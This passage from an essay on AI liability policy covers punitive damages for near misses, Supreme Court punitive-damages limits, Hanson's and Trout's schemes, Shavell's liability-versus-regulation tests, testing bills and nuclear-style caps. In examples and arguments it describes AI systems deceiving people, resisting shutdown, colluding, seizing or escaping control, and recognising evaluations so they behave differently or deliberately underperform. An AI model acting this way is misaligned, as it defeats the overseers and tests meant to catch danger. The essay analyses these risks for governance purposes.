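*Deterrence and Damages* argues that multiplying damages in this way is "almost never necessary", because other remedies, often much smaller, can deter equally well. Under negligence, for instance, a developer that can avoid all liability by taking reasonable care may take that care even when the award is well below the full multiple. A strictly liable developer must pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, so Weil's version probably has less room for smaller awards.

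### Precautions against the small harm and the large one

The last fraction in the formula adjusts for how much precautions against the claimant's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Weil calls this an elasticity. If precautions that halve the patients' expected harm also halve the chance of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the chance of catastrophe by only 10%, it is 0.2.

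Suppose the trial system also leaks other people's medical records, which costs them $10 million, and that better data security would do little to prevent the catastrophe. The deceived patients' injuries have an elasticity of 1 and the leak has an elasticity of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. The deceived patients would share about $1.67 billion in punitive damages, and the victims of the leak would share about $330 million. The developer would therefore save more by making the system honest than by securing its database.

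The fraction divides up the $2 billion without reducing the total. If every compensable harm a system could do had an elasticity of 0.2, the fraction would be one for every claimant and the developer would still owe the full amount. This is hard to reconcile with Weil's comments under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, where he says punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large one. A formula that matched this description would multiply by *EP* alone, and developers would then pay too little for the risk.

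The weighting matters because a developer might prevent near misses without making its systems safer. For example, it could stop the trial system from contacting patients directly, which would prevent this lawsuit but leave the system just as prone to deceive people elsewhere. Suppose the change cuts the chance of the near miss from 10% to 1% but leaves the 0.2% chance of catastrophe unchanged. With a fixed award of $2 billion, the developer's expected punitive damages fall from $200 million to $20 million, so it would pay up to $180 million for a change that doesn't make catastrophe less likely.

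Scaling the award removes this reward in theory, because the award rises from $20 billion to $200 billion and the developer still expects to pay $2 billion. But if the developer can pay at most $10 billion, its expected payment falls from $1 billion to $100 million, and the change is worth even more to it than before. Weil acknowledges in the post that a developer that eliminated compensable harm entirely would pay nothing under any version.

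He told AXRP that he worries about this failure. His scheme makes near misses very expensive for developers, but an ideal policy would leave them some reason to let small problems come to light, because everyone else can also learn about the risks from them.

Near misses may also be rare for the most dangerous systems. AXRP host Daniel Filan suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with little in between. Weil replied that some systems would pursue only the task at hand, so the prospect of getting caught afterwards would not deter them, and that others would try to seize control and fail. Even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one might. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show that systems can cause limited harm without causing a catastrophe, but it is unclear how closely such incidents are related to extinction.

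Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that if catastrophes short of extinction are correlated with extinction risks, reducing the risk of such catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction. However, Trout warns that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. The argument gives some support to the idea behind the elasticities, but a few sick patients are much further from a catastrophe than a catastrophe is from extinction.

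Weil says he knows of no strong reason to expect near misses to be rare, and that the expectation of punitive damages could deter developers even if no court ever awarded them. But in *The limits of liability*, he accepts that the mechanism fails for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He writes in his Noema essay that governments may then need to fall back on approving models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

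### What American courts allow

Under current law the patients would probably get no punitive damages, because they would have to prove malice or recklessness. Weil told AXRP that recklessness is a step above ordinary negligence, and he expects even negligence to be hard to prove against an AI developer. The system deceived the patients, but the people who deployed it may have believed it was safe.

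Economists and lawyers who think mainly about deterrence have long disliked the requirement of egregious conduct for punitive damages. Calandrillo, a law professor at the University of Washington, sees no justifiable basis for it and would impose punitive damages without such conduct where a defendant has escaped liability before. Courts have not adopted the Polinsky and Shavell rule, and Weil expects them to be no more receptive to his own proposal. He suspects that many judges see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, which fits a malicious defendant better than an unlucky company.

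Courts could apply strict liability to frontier AI by treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity, but Weil sees no similar way for them to drop the malice requirement for punitive damages in AI cases alone. They would have to change the rule for all of tort law, so he thinks the change is more likely to come from legislation. A state legislature could remove the requirement by statute.

The constitutional limits are harder to change. An article from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, describes the Supreme Court's standards for punitive damages as incremental, tentative, and focused on how reprehensible the conduct was and on the ratio of punitive to actual damages. Five decisions matter most for Weil's proposal.

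| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages under review | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO v Alliance* (1993) | $19,000 | $10M | 526 to 1 | Upheld |
| *BMW v Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2M | 500 to 1 | Struck down |
| *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) | $1M | $145M | 145 to 1 | Struck down |
| *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5M | 97 to 1 | Sent back to the state court |
| *Exxon v Baker* (2008) | $507.5M | $2.5B | 5 to 1 | Cut to 1 to 1 |
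| Weil's clinical trial | $10M | $2B | 200 to 1 | |

*Gore* concerned a repainted car that BMW had sold as new. The Supreme Court set out three tests for whether an award is too high: how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm, and how it compares with the civil penalties for similar conduct. It also said that a defendant must have fair notice of how severe the penalty could be. In *State Farm*, a case about an insurer that refused to settle a claim, the Court added that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages will satisfy due process. A ratio of nine to one would give the trial patients $90 million in total, less than a twentieth of what Weil's example requires.

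*TXO* helps Weil more. An oil and gas company made a worthless claim to land to try to win back royalties, and the owners lost only the $19,000 they spent on lawyers to defeat it. The plurality compared the $10 million punitive award with what the owners could have lost if the scheme had worked. They quoted the example of a man who fires into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, but who might still deserve to pay thousands. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* says no precedent exists for calculating punitive damages from unrealised risks, and *TXO* is probably the closest. But the company in *TXO* acted in bad faith and the gunman was reckless. A 0.2% chance of harm also hardly fits the Court's later wording in *Gore*, which refers to harm that is *likely* to result.

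*Philip Morris* is the most serious obstacle to punitive damages for near misses. A smoker's widow sued over his death, and the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the case, though jurors may consider such harm when they decide how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court also said that the potential harm counted in its earlier decisions was potential harm to the plaintiff.

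Almost all of the $1 trillion loss in Weil's example would fall on people who are not in court. Even if the catastrophe would have killed all 100 patients, a 0.2% chance of losing a life valued at $10 million is an expected loss of $20,000 per patient. That comes to $2 million for the group, a thousandth of the punitive damages.

The Supreme Court decided *Exxon v Baker*, which arose from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, under federal maritime law rather than the Constitution, so the decision does not bind state courts. It still suggests how the justices might react to a very large award. They were troubled by how unpredictable punitive damages can be, and for conduct that was reckless but not malicious, they limited punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages.

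Legislation would solve some of these problems. Weil thinks a statute would give developers the notice that due process requires, and a statute that set civil penalties on the same scale as the punitive damages would help with the third test in *Gore*. A statute could not overrule *Philip Morris*, but a legislature might avoid that decision by making the charge a penalty owed to the state. An agency would then bring the case, and the scheme would look more like regulation than tort law.

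### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

The jury in the clinical trial case needs to know that the chance of catastrophe was 0.2%. If the chance was actually 0.02%, the right award is a tenth as large, and nothing in the patients' medical records will help the jury decide which figure is correct.

Weil suggests basing the estimate on tests of the model. Evaluators would list the ways the model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the probability that the model is capable of it and the probability that the model would do it if it could.

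Suppose there are two such pathways. There is a 10% chance that the system could help release a dangerous virus, and a 1% chance that it would if able. There is also a 50% chance that it could disable a national power grid, and a 0.2% chance that it would if able. Either event would do $1 trillion of harm. Each pathway then contributes $1 billion of expected harm, and together they give the $2 billion in Weil's example. He treats such a total as a minimum because the evaluators may have missed other pathways. He also proposes that they look for general warning signs, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

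Dangerous capability tests are an obvious way to estimate the first of the two probabilities, but the second is much harder to measure. If evaluators ran a simulated opportunity 1,000 times and the model never took it, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, above the 0.2% assumed for the power grid. A model that recognised the simulation might also behave differently outside it.

Weil grants that this is a formidable problem but argues that regulators face it too. Any programme to reduce AI risk depends at least implicitly on an estimate of how large the risk is, because without one nobody can tell which precautions are worthwhile. A regulator has to make that estimate before release, and also has to know what the developer should do about the risk. A jury makes its estimate after a particular system has failed, and hears experts from both sides explain what the failure means.

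The second half of this reply is weaker than it looks. In his post on the formula, Weil defines *N* as the risk a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the system, and says that the later near miss should not change that estimate. The jury therefore can't use the failure as direct evidence that the risk was high. Weil told AXRP that the failure may still reveal what the developer knew or should have known, and he writes in the post that it can help evaluators decide which pathways to examine. Both are advantages, but they are smaller than the advantage of knowing more. Jurors who have just heard from 100 sick patients may also find it hard to ignore the outcome.

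A regulator deciding how strict to be with a model needs some view of the risk. But a law that only requires developers to test for hacking ability and publish the results can work without anyone putting a dollar value on extinction, whereas a jury under Weil's proposal has to name a sum.

Weil argues that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they are not systematically biased, because their errors will average out and developers will respond to the award they expect. This works only if developers can pay whatever a jury awards. Suppose half of all juries would award $1 billion and the other half $19 billion. The average award is $10 billion, but a company with only $10 billion expects to pay $5.5 billion, because it can pay only $10 billion of the larger award. Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and highly variable, and fears that developers would find good lawyers a safer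 investment than better safeguards.

### Fixed formulas and fees

Before Weil wrote his paper, the economist Robin Hanson had proposed a way to avoid estimating the probability of catastrophe. His blog post *Foom Liability* is about "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control and it kills everyone. Hanson thinks this is less likely than many people fear, and wants a policy that imposes little burden if he is right and helps a great deal if he is wrong. He argues that because the scenario is so specific, there should be many near misses for every full disaster.

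Hanson would impose strict liability, require insurance, and set damages with the formula *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*. *H* is the victims' harm, and *M* and *F* are fixed numbers for lawmakers to choose. *N*, which has a different meaning here from Weil's *N*, counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
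- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner

Because *M* is always above zero, even a tiny injury can lead to substantial damages if enough of the conditions are present.

Hanson gives no values for *M* and *F*, so this example uses $10 million for *M* and 3 for *F*. The clinical trial might meet three conditions: the system acted as an agent, it deceived people, and its owner monitored it badly. Damages would then be $20 million × 27, or $540 million. If the jury decided that the system could also do a wide range of tasks, damages would rise to $1.62 billion. Meeting all eight conditions would bring them to about $131 billion.

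These jumps support Weil's criticism of the formula. He told AXRP that it seems fairly arbitrary, that it weights every condition equally, and that many of the conditions are matters of degree, so juries would keep much of the discretion Hanson wants to take away. If a system improved itself a little, for example, jurors would have to decide whether to triple the damages. Still, jurors can more easily judge what a system did than estimate the odds of extinction. Weil agrees that a simpler formula would be valuable if it tracked the real risk closely enough, and says a legislature could write one into law.

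Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, said he could see Hanson's scheme helping if every country enforced it. A reply on LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, calls the scheme a modest improvement on a pause or a ban, though its author's first reaction was that it was close to a total ban.

Instead of relying on near misses, Trout proposes that developers above a certain level of computing power pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run. An agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they are. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays respondents more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. Someone who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. The agency could leave a developer's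 answers out when it calculates that developer's own fee, so that the developer couldn't lower the fee by understating the risk.

A developer would owe the fee whether or not anything went wrong, and could not avoid it by suppressing near misses. The fee would therefore work even for dangers that come without warning. It also would not punish developers for harm to strangers, so *Philip Morris* should not be an obstacle. But a survey can only collect experts' beliefs, and experts disagree enormously about extinction. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. He also recommends tying the fee to the computing power used in training, which is open to Weil's objection that a tax on model size treats careful and careless developers alike.

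## The case for required testing, with liability in support

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law should have an important but subsidiary role. They want it to fill the gap until the United States seriously regulates frontier AI, and to support the regulation after that. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation, but they point out that civil aviation, nuclear power and food production all have both. Weil's essay calling tort law the centrepiece of AI governance was a reply to this paper.

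In one example, a company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people could misuse it. Within months, a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that causes millions of dollars in damage. The company may well be liable, because a court could find that a reasonable developer would have checked. A testing law would have required that check before the release.

Ramakrishnan has since become firmer about the need for rules. In a *Wall Street Journal* article of September 2024, he said detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026, he was describing strong regulation as urgent and wanted officials or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks. He still prefers negligence to strict liability for the lawsuits that would remain.

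### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation suits an activity better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company that causes harm can pay for it, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thought it broadly sensible that, in practice, liability governs most everyday accidents while direct rules govern activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

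Liability has the advantage of drawing on the knowledge of frontier developers, who know far more about their models than officials do. Companies produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to a Stanford report that Ramakrishnan quotes, and they have much of the leading expertise.

But a company can know a lot about its model and still misjudge the risk. Suppose five developers each have a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they estimate that chance at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%. The developer with the lowest estimate expects to pay the least in damages, so it is the most likely to go ahead. This resembles the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the value of the prize. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this a strong reason to require precautions from every company, whatever its own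 estimate of the risk.

Officials may also know things that developers don't. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) finds that a rule can correct companies' mistake when they underestimate a danger that the regulator understands. For example, an intelligence agency might know which step in making a nerve agent a terrorist group has so far failed to complete, and could ask testers to check whether a model helps with it.

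Regulation works better than liability where companies can't pay for the harm, because a duty to test applies regardless of a developer's assets. Ramakrishnan adds that approaching bankruptcy can make a company more reckless. If a developer worth $50 billion expects to lose a $60 billion lawsuit, it risks little more by rushing out a dangerous model that might earn enough to save it. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to address harms too large for companies to pay for.

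Regulation also does better when a company might escape a lawsuit. If a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The hospital families would know that someone had attacked the hospitals, but if the attacker ran a downloaded model on his own computer, they might find nothing to connect the attack to a developer. They would also have to persuade a court that the developer should answer for a criminal's actions. Some courts have rejected such claims against gun makers even though the misuse was foreseeable, and judges sometimes limit liability because it looks enormous.

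The families would also need expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan suspects that many of the best-qualified people still own shares in the companies where they used to work, and the independent groups that test models rely on the developers for access. A testing law would have to rely on the same few experts, but it could at least give them a legal right to examine the models, so they would not lose access by reporting unfavorable results.

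The running costs are harder to compare. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. However, it incurs those costs only when someone is harmed, while a regulator costs money every year. There are so few frontier developers that inspecting them would probably cost little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry spends, though delaying harmless models might cost more than the inspections.

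In a catastrophe, a developer's ability to pay damages probably matters more than its knowledge of the risks. That knowledge protects the public only if the developer has a reason to act on it, and the threat of damages gives it little reason to prevent losses far larger than it could pay. Liability may work well enough on its own for smaller harms that victims can trace, such as a chatbot leaking a customer's medical records.

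### Combining a minimum standard with liability

Shavell's model also shows why a legislature might want both regulation and liability. Companies in the model differ in how much harm they could do, but the regulator can't tell them apart, so it has to set one standard for all. The companies know their own risks but take too little care, because they might not be able to pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit.

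If a company spends *x* on care, it has a probability *p*(*x*) of causing harm *h*. Society would like it to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under liability, the company minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that someone sues after the harm and *y* is the most the company can pay. Whenever *q* is below one or *y* is below *h*, the company counts less than the full harm and spends too little.

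In the invented example below, seven developers each have a model that could cause $1 billion of harm, and an eighth has a model that could cause $25 billion. Spending $10 million on care reduces the chance of harm to 1%, and each doubling of that spending halves the chance. Every developer could pay full damages, but a developer that causes harm has only a one in four chance of being sued.

| Rule | Spending by each of the seven | Spending by the eighth | Total spending and expected harm |
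|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | $10M | $50M | $240M |
| Liability alone | $5M | $25M | $300M |
| Best single standard, without liability | $20M | $20M | $320M |
| $10M minimum with liability | $10M | $25M | $265M |

Under liability alone, all eight developers spend half of what they should on safety, though the most dangerous one spends the most. The best single standard is too strict for the other seven and much too lax for the most dangerous one. If the legislature uses both liability and a standard, it can set a minimum that suits the seven and rely on the threat of lawsuits to make the most dangerous developer do more.

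This works only while the threat of a lawsuit is strong enough. If the chance of a lawsuit fell below about 9%, the regulator would do better to require $20 million from everyone, and liability would add nothing. The standard would be unnecessary if every victim sued and every developer could pay in full. For a catastrophe that no company could pay for, prevention would depend almost entirely on the rules. The hospital attack is an intermediate case, because a large developer could afford the damages but might well avoid paying them.

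Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, find a reason to combine liability with safety regulation even if companies can pay damages and are always sued. They study negligence, under which a company has to guess what a court will later regard as reasonable care. The working paper version by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) gives genetic engineering as an example of a new technology for which this is especially hard to guess.

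Extra care makes an accident less likely and makes a court less likely to find the company careless. If the company knows roughly how much care the court will require, a little more care may determine whether it pays full damages or nothing, so it may take more care than society needs. If the court could require almost any level of care, a little more hardly changes the company's chance of winning, and the company may take too little.

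Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer thinks a court is equally likely to expect it to spend $10 million or $80 million on safety testing. The right-hand columns show the developer's spending on tests plus the damages it expects to pay.

| Spending on tests | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost with no minimum | Developer's cost with a $20M minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
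| $10M | $60M | $70M | $40M | not allowed |
| $20M | $44M | $64M | $42M | $64M |
| $30M | $30M | $60M | $45M | $60M |
| $80M | $15M | $95M | $80M | $80M |

With no minimum, the developer spends $10 million, which is cheapest for it but not for society. Once the law sets a $20 million minimum, the developer knows that no court will accept $10 million as reasonable. It therefore expects the court to require $80 million and to make it pay for any harm if it has spent less. Since $80 million is too expensive, the developer accepts liability and spends $30 million, which minimizes its total cost and is also the best amount for society.

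The legal minimum in the example is lower than the amount the developer ends up spending. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a minimum standard should normally be below the ideal level of care when negligence liability also applies. They also find that a minimum standard can make matters worse, because a company that already takes too much care out of fear of the courts will take even more. The result needed one more mild assumption, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) supplied in a comment on the paper.

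Frontier AI developers seem likely to do too little testing, since courts have barely begun to decide how much is reasonable. But this uncertainty is not a reason to add a testing law to Weil's proposal, because a strictly liable developer does not have to guess how much testing a court will consider reasonable. The case for combining a testing law with strict liability depends instead on Shavell's points that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause or may escape a lawsuit.

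Deaths are a further reason to combine rules with negligence, because money can't fully compensate the victims. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, find that negligence alone works imperfectly in such cases. Their model covers activities where potential victims can reduce their own exposure, but hospital patients can do very little about a cyberattack.

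### Testing laws and bills

The European Union already requires testing. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, companies must use state-of-the-art methods to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

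According to the Act's recitals, people keep their existing rights to compensation, including under product liability law. If the hospitals were in Rotterdam, the families could still seek compensation under the Product Liability Directive, even if the developer had run every test the Act requires.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but Illinois provides for audits in SB 315. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in the summer of 2026, is competing with a draft from Anthropic, which confirmed in October that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers. In the Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

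The draft bill described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The policy framework behind the draft would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

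The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

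The hospital attack's two hundred deaths are enough to meet that threshold, but it would be difficult to show beforehand that the risk was near. An evaluator might find that the model could break into practice networks but not know of anyone planning to attack a hospital. The model would stay on sale if the judge required evidence of a particular threat, but the government could stop its sale if proven hacking ability and weak safeguards were enough.

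The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including Illinois's audit requirement. Baker Botts does not list injury claims, or liability laws such as California's AB 316, among the laws that would be overridden, so the hospital families could probably still sue. But they might find it harder to win, because American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and the families could not cite breaches of state laws that no longer applied. Their chances would depend largely on whether they could rely on breaches of the new federal duties instead.

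A federal safety law can also block lawsuits without saying so. In *Geier v American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a car without an airbag argued that Honda should have fitted one. The safety statute expressly preserved ordinary tort claims, but the Supreme Court still rejected hers because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, and her claim would have taken that choice away. An AI developer could argue that Congress had decided which tests to require and left the rest to the companies. The savings clause that Weil wants in any safety law would help claimants, but *Geier* shows that it might not be enough.

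*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 7 October a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks. A law that combined the two approaches would be close to what van der Merwe and colleagues recommend.

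### Tests that miss the danger

A required test protects people only from the dangers it can detect, and the Stanford report that Ramakrishnan cites found that AI models were outpacing the benchmarks used to measure them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, performance rose from 60% to almost 100% of the human baseline within a year.

SWE-bench Verified measures ordinary programming, but a test of hacking ability can reach its limit in the same way. Once every new model completes all the practice break-ins, the test still shows that they are dangerous but no longer shows which is most dangerous. A law that blocked every model with the top score would then block all of them. To allow them, regulators would need a harder test to tell which ones required stronger safeguards.

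Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the model would pick out the test about 83% of the time. Google has since released more capable models.

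A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. Recognition is most concerning when testers want to know what a model would choose to do, because the model might refuse to attack a network it believes is part of a test and attack a real one later. It distorts a test of what the model can do only if the model deliberately performs badly. Neither problem would show in the score, so an official could mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

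Weil's objection to regulation is strongest here. If every test misses the danger, a strictly liable developer still pays for the catastrophe, while a developer whose only duty was to run the tests has already met it. But the threat of damages can influence a release only if the developer sees the danger beforehand, which requires much the same tests. If no test reveals the danger, strict liability still compensates the hospital families but probably doesn't prevent the attack.

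A legislature can reduce the problem by leaving the choice of tests open, as the EU does by asking for state-of-the-art methods. It can also require developers to look for unfamiliar dangers. Ramakrishnan accepts that nobody yet understands some of the worst risks well, including a model escaping human control, and sees this as a reason for the law to require investigation. He worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for such risks and disclosing what they find. Testing can also cause harm, since some of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents happened during evaluations.

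These weaknesses are a good reason to keep lawsuits alongside the tests. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a court can consider each case after the harm happens, without waiting for a regulator to update its rules. They also think companies would find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency, though they acknowledge that industries have lobbied successfully for changes to tort law.

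### Lawsuits after a passed test

A developer could argue in court that it passed every required test. American courts usually give this argument, known as the regulatory compliance defence, limited weight. Obeying the rules is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more.

If the model the hospital attacker used had passed a required hacking test, the developer would tell the jury that government-approved methods had found no serious danger. The families might reply that the test was out of date or that other companies used better ones. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in this way, because American courts ask what was reasonable, not merely what was common. A developer that ignored a widely followed industry standard could therefore lose even if no law required compliance.

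The test results could also help the families show that a cyberattack was foreseeable, if the model had completed most of the practice break-ins and the developer had released it with weak safeguards. A law that merely requires the test gives the developer little protection when the result is bad, but the developer would have a much better argument if officials had reviewed the result and approved the release.

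Under strict liability, passing a test shouldn't affect the compensation a developer owes. It could affect punitive damages, because claimants currently have to prove malice or recklessness to get them, and a developer that had honestly completed every official test would be hard to portray as reckless. Weil's plan for near misses would therefore work poorly alongside a testing law unless a legislature also removed the need to prove malice or recklessness.

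Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, compliance with legal requirements is a defence only if the manufacturer proves that complying caused the defect. A law that required developers to test for hacking ability would not force them to sell a model with weak safeguards, so the defence would be unlikely to help the developer in the Rotterdam case.

Official approval can have a stronger effect in the United States, depending on how Congress words the law. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient during heart surgery. The Supreme Court rejected the lawsuit because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before sale and the statute barred states from adding their own requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm sue a drug maker over a warning label that the same agency had approved. The law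 on drugs had no similar clause. A federal law that required approval for frontier models and barred additional state requirements could stop the hospital families from suing at all.

A full compliance defence would also change how much care developers take. In the example with a $20 million minimum, the developer spends $30 million because it still expects to pay for any harm. If meeting the minimum protected it from every claim, it would spend only $20 million, and the total cost to society would rise from $60 million to $64 million. The regulator could bring the total back to $60 million by requiring the developer to spend $30 million, but it would have to know that this was the right amount.

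## The case for capping or limiting liability

Some scholars and lawmakers would limit what a developer has to pay after a catastrophe. A liability cap sets a legal maximum on what the developer pays for one event, as American law does for nuclear power. Conditional immunity frees the developer from paying anything if it meets conditions such as publishing a safety plan.

### How nuclear power's cap works

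Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power and to make sure that money would be available for the victims of an accident. It has since extended the Act to 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* sets out who pays, in this order:

1. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. Every site must carry this much cover, which cost an average of about $1.5 million in 2025.
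2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This layer can raise about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that the damage may exceed both layers, the owners can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Congress decides whether to provide further relief.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total from the first two layers at $15.5 billion per accident, and the surcharge brings it to just over $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress must then review the accident and do what is necessary for "full and prompt compensation to the public". The victims of a very large accident would therefore depend on what a future Congress chose to do.

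No American accident has come close to testing that promise. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million they had available.

Suppose a similar scheme covered the hospital attack. At $10 million per death, two hundred deaths would cost $2 billion. Insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the companies would share the remaining $1.5 billion. Split across 95 reactors, that would be about $16 million each, and the operator at fault would pay no more per reactor than any other. Split equally among five AI developers, it would be $300 million each. The families would get their money, but $1.2 billion of it would come from four companies uninvolved in the attack. Sharing gives each company a reason to worry about the others' safety, but it also makes what a company pays depend less on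 its own carelessness.

### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapts the nuclear model to AI. He would make frontier developers liable for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, how the system failed, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target. An attack on critical infrastructure could qualify, so the hospital attack probably would.

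Liability for these events would be exclusive as well as strict, meaning that only the developer would owe the victims anything. Even if the hospitals had bought badly designed security software, the families could claim only from the AI developer. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent such harm most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous. Exclusive liability also saves the cost of suing several companies and keeps an insurer from paying out on several policies after one disaster. The drawback is that the security company would have less reason to improve its software.

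Trout would cap developers' liability and require them to insure against it. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so Trout would set the cap well above what developers could otherwise pay, to avoid encouraging carelessness.

A liability cap combined with compulsory insurance could make a developer pay more than it would under unlimited liability without insurance. In a hypothetical case, a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $300 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $300 million. With unlimited liability and no insurance, the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million and the public bears the other $250 million. With a $200 billion cap and compulsory insurance up to that amount, a fair premium would be $200 million, leaving the public to bear $100 million of expected harm.

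The effect in this example comes from the insurance, which a legislature could require without setting a cap. Trout favors the cap on the grounds that insurers would charge prohibitive premiums for a risk that was both unlimited and very uncertain. Even $200 billion is 400 times the private insurance that each nuclear site carries.

Trout also doubts that a higher cap would make developers more careful. He expects them to run out of useful precautions at some point, so a cap much above, say, $200 billion would only make them build or release less. He gives no evidence for that figure. Weil could accept this prediction and count it in favor of a higher cap, since discouraging some releases is part of his case for strict liability. Trout replies that frontier AI may benefit many people who don't pay for it, which justifies keeping premiums affordable.

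### Who bears the largest losses

Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI because it makes the public bear the cost of the largest accidents. He can see a case for this with nuclear power, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, and nuclear plants have proved much safer than coal or gas plants. But nobody can yet write rules that would make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, short of banning models above some level of capability. He therefore wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst disasters. He thinks the nuclear model makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes.

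The Price-Anderson Act capped the nuclear industry's liability, but the industry also had to accept strict safety rules. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which recommends a similar arrangement for AI, credits the Act with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market and power companies the cover they needed to build. Weil points out that the accompanying regulation, which Congress strengthened in 1974, later stopped almost all nuclear development. An AI law that copied the cap without the safety rules would spare developers the main burden the nuclear industry accepted in exchange for limited liability.

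Weil's objection is strongest against a cap that lets developers pay nothing for the risk above it. Trout wants to charge developers a fee for each training run in exchange for government cover for uninsurable losses. If the fee accurately reflected the risk, developers would pay in advance for the liability that the cap removed.
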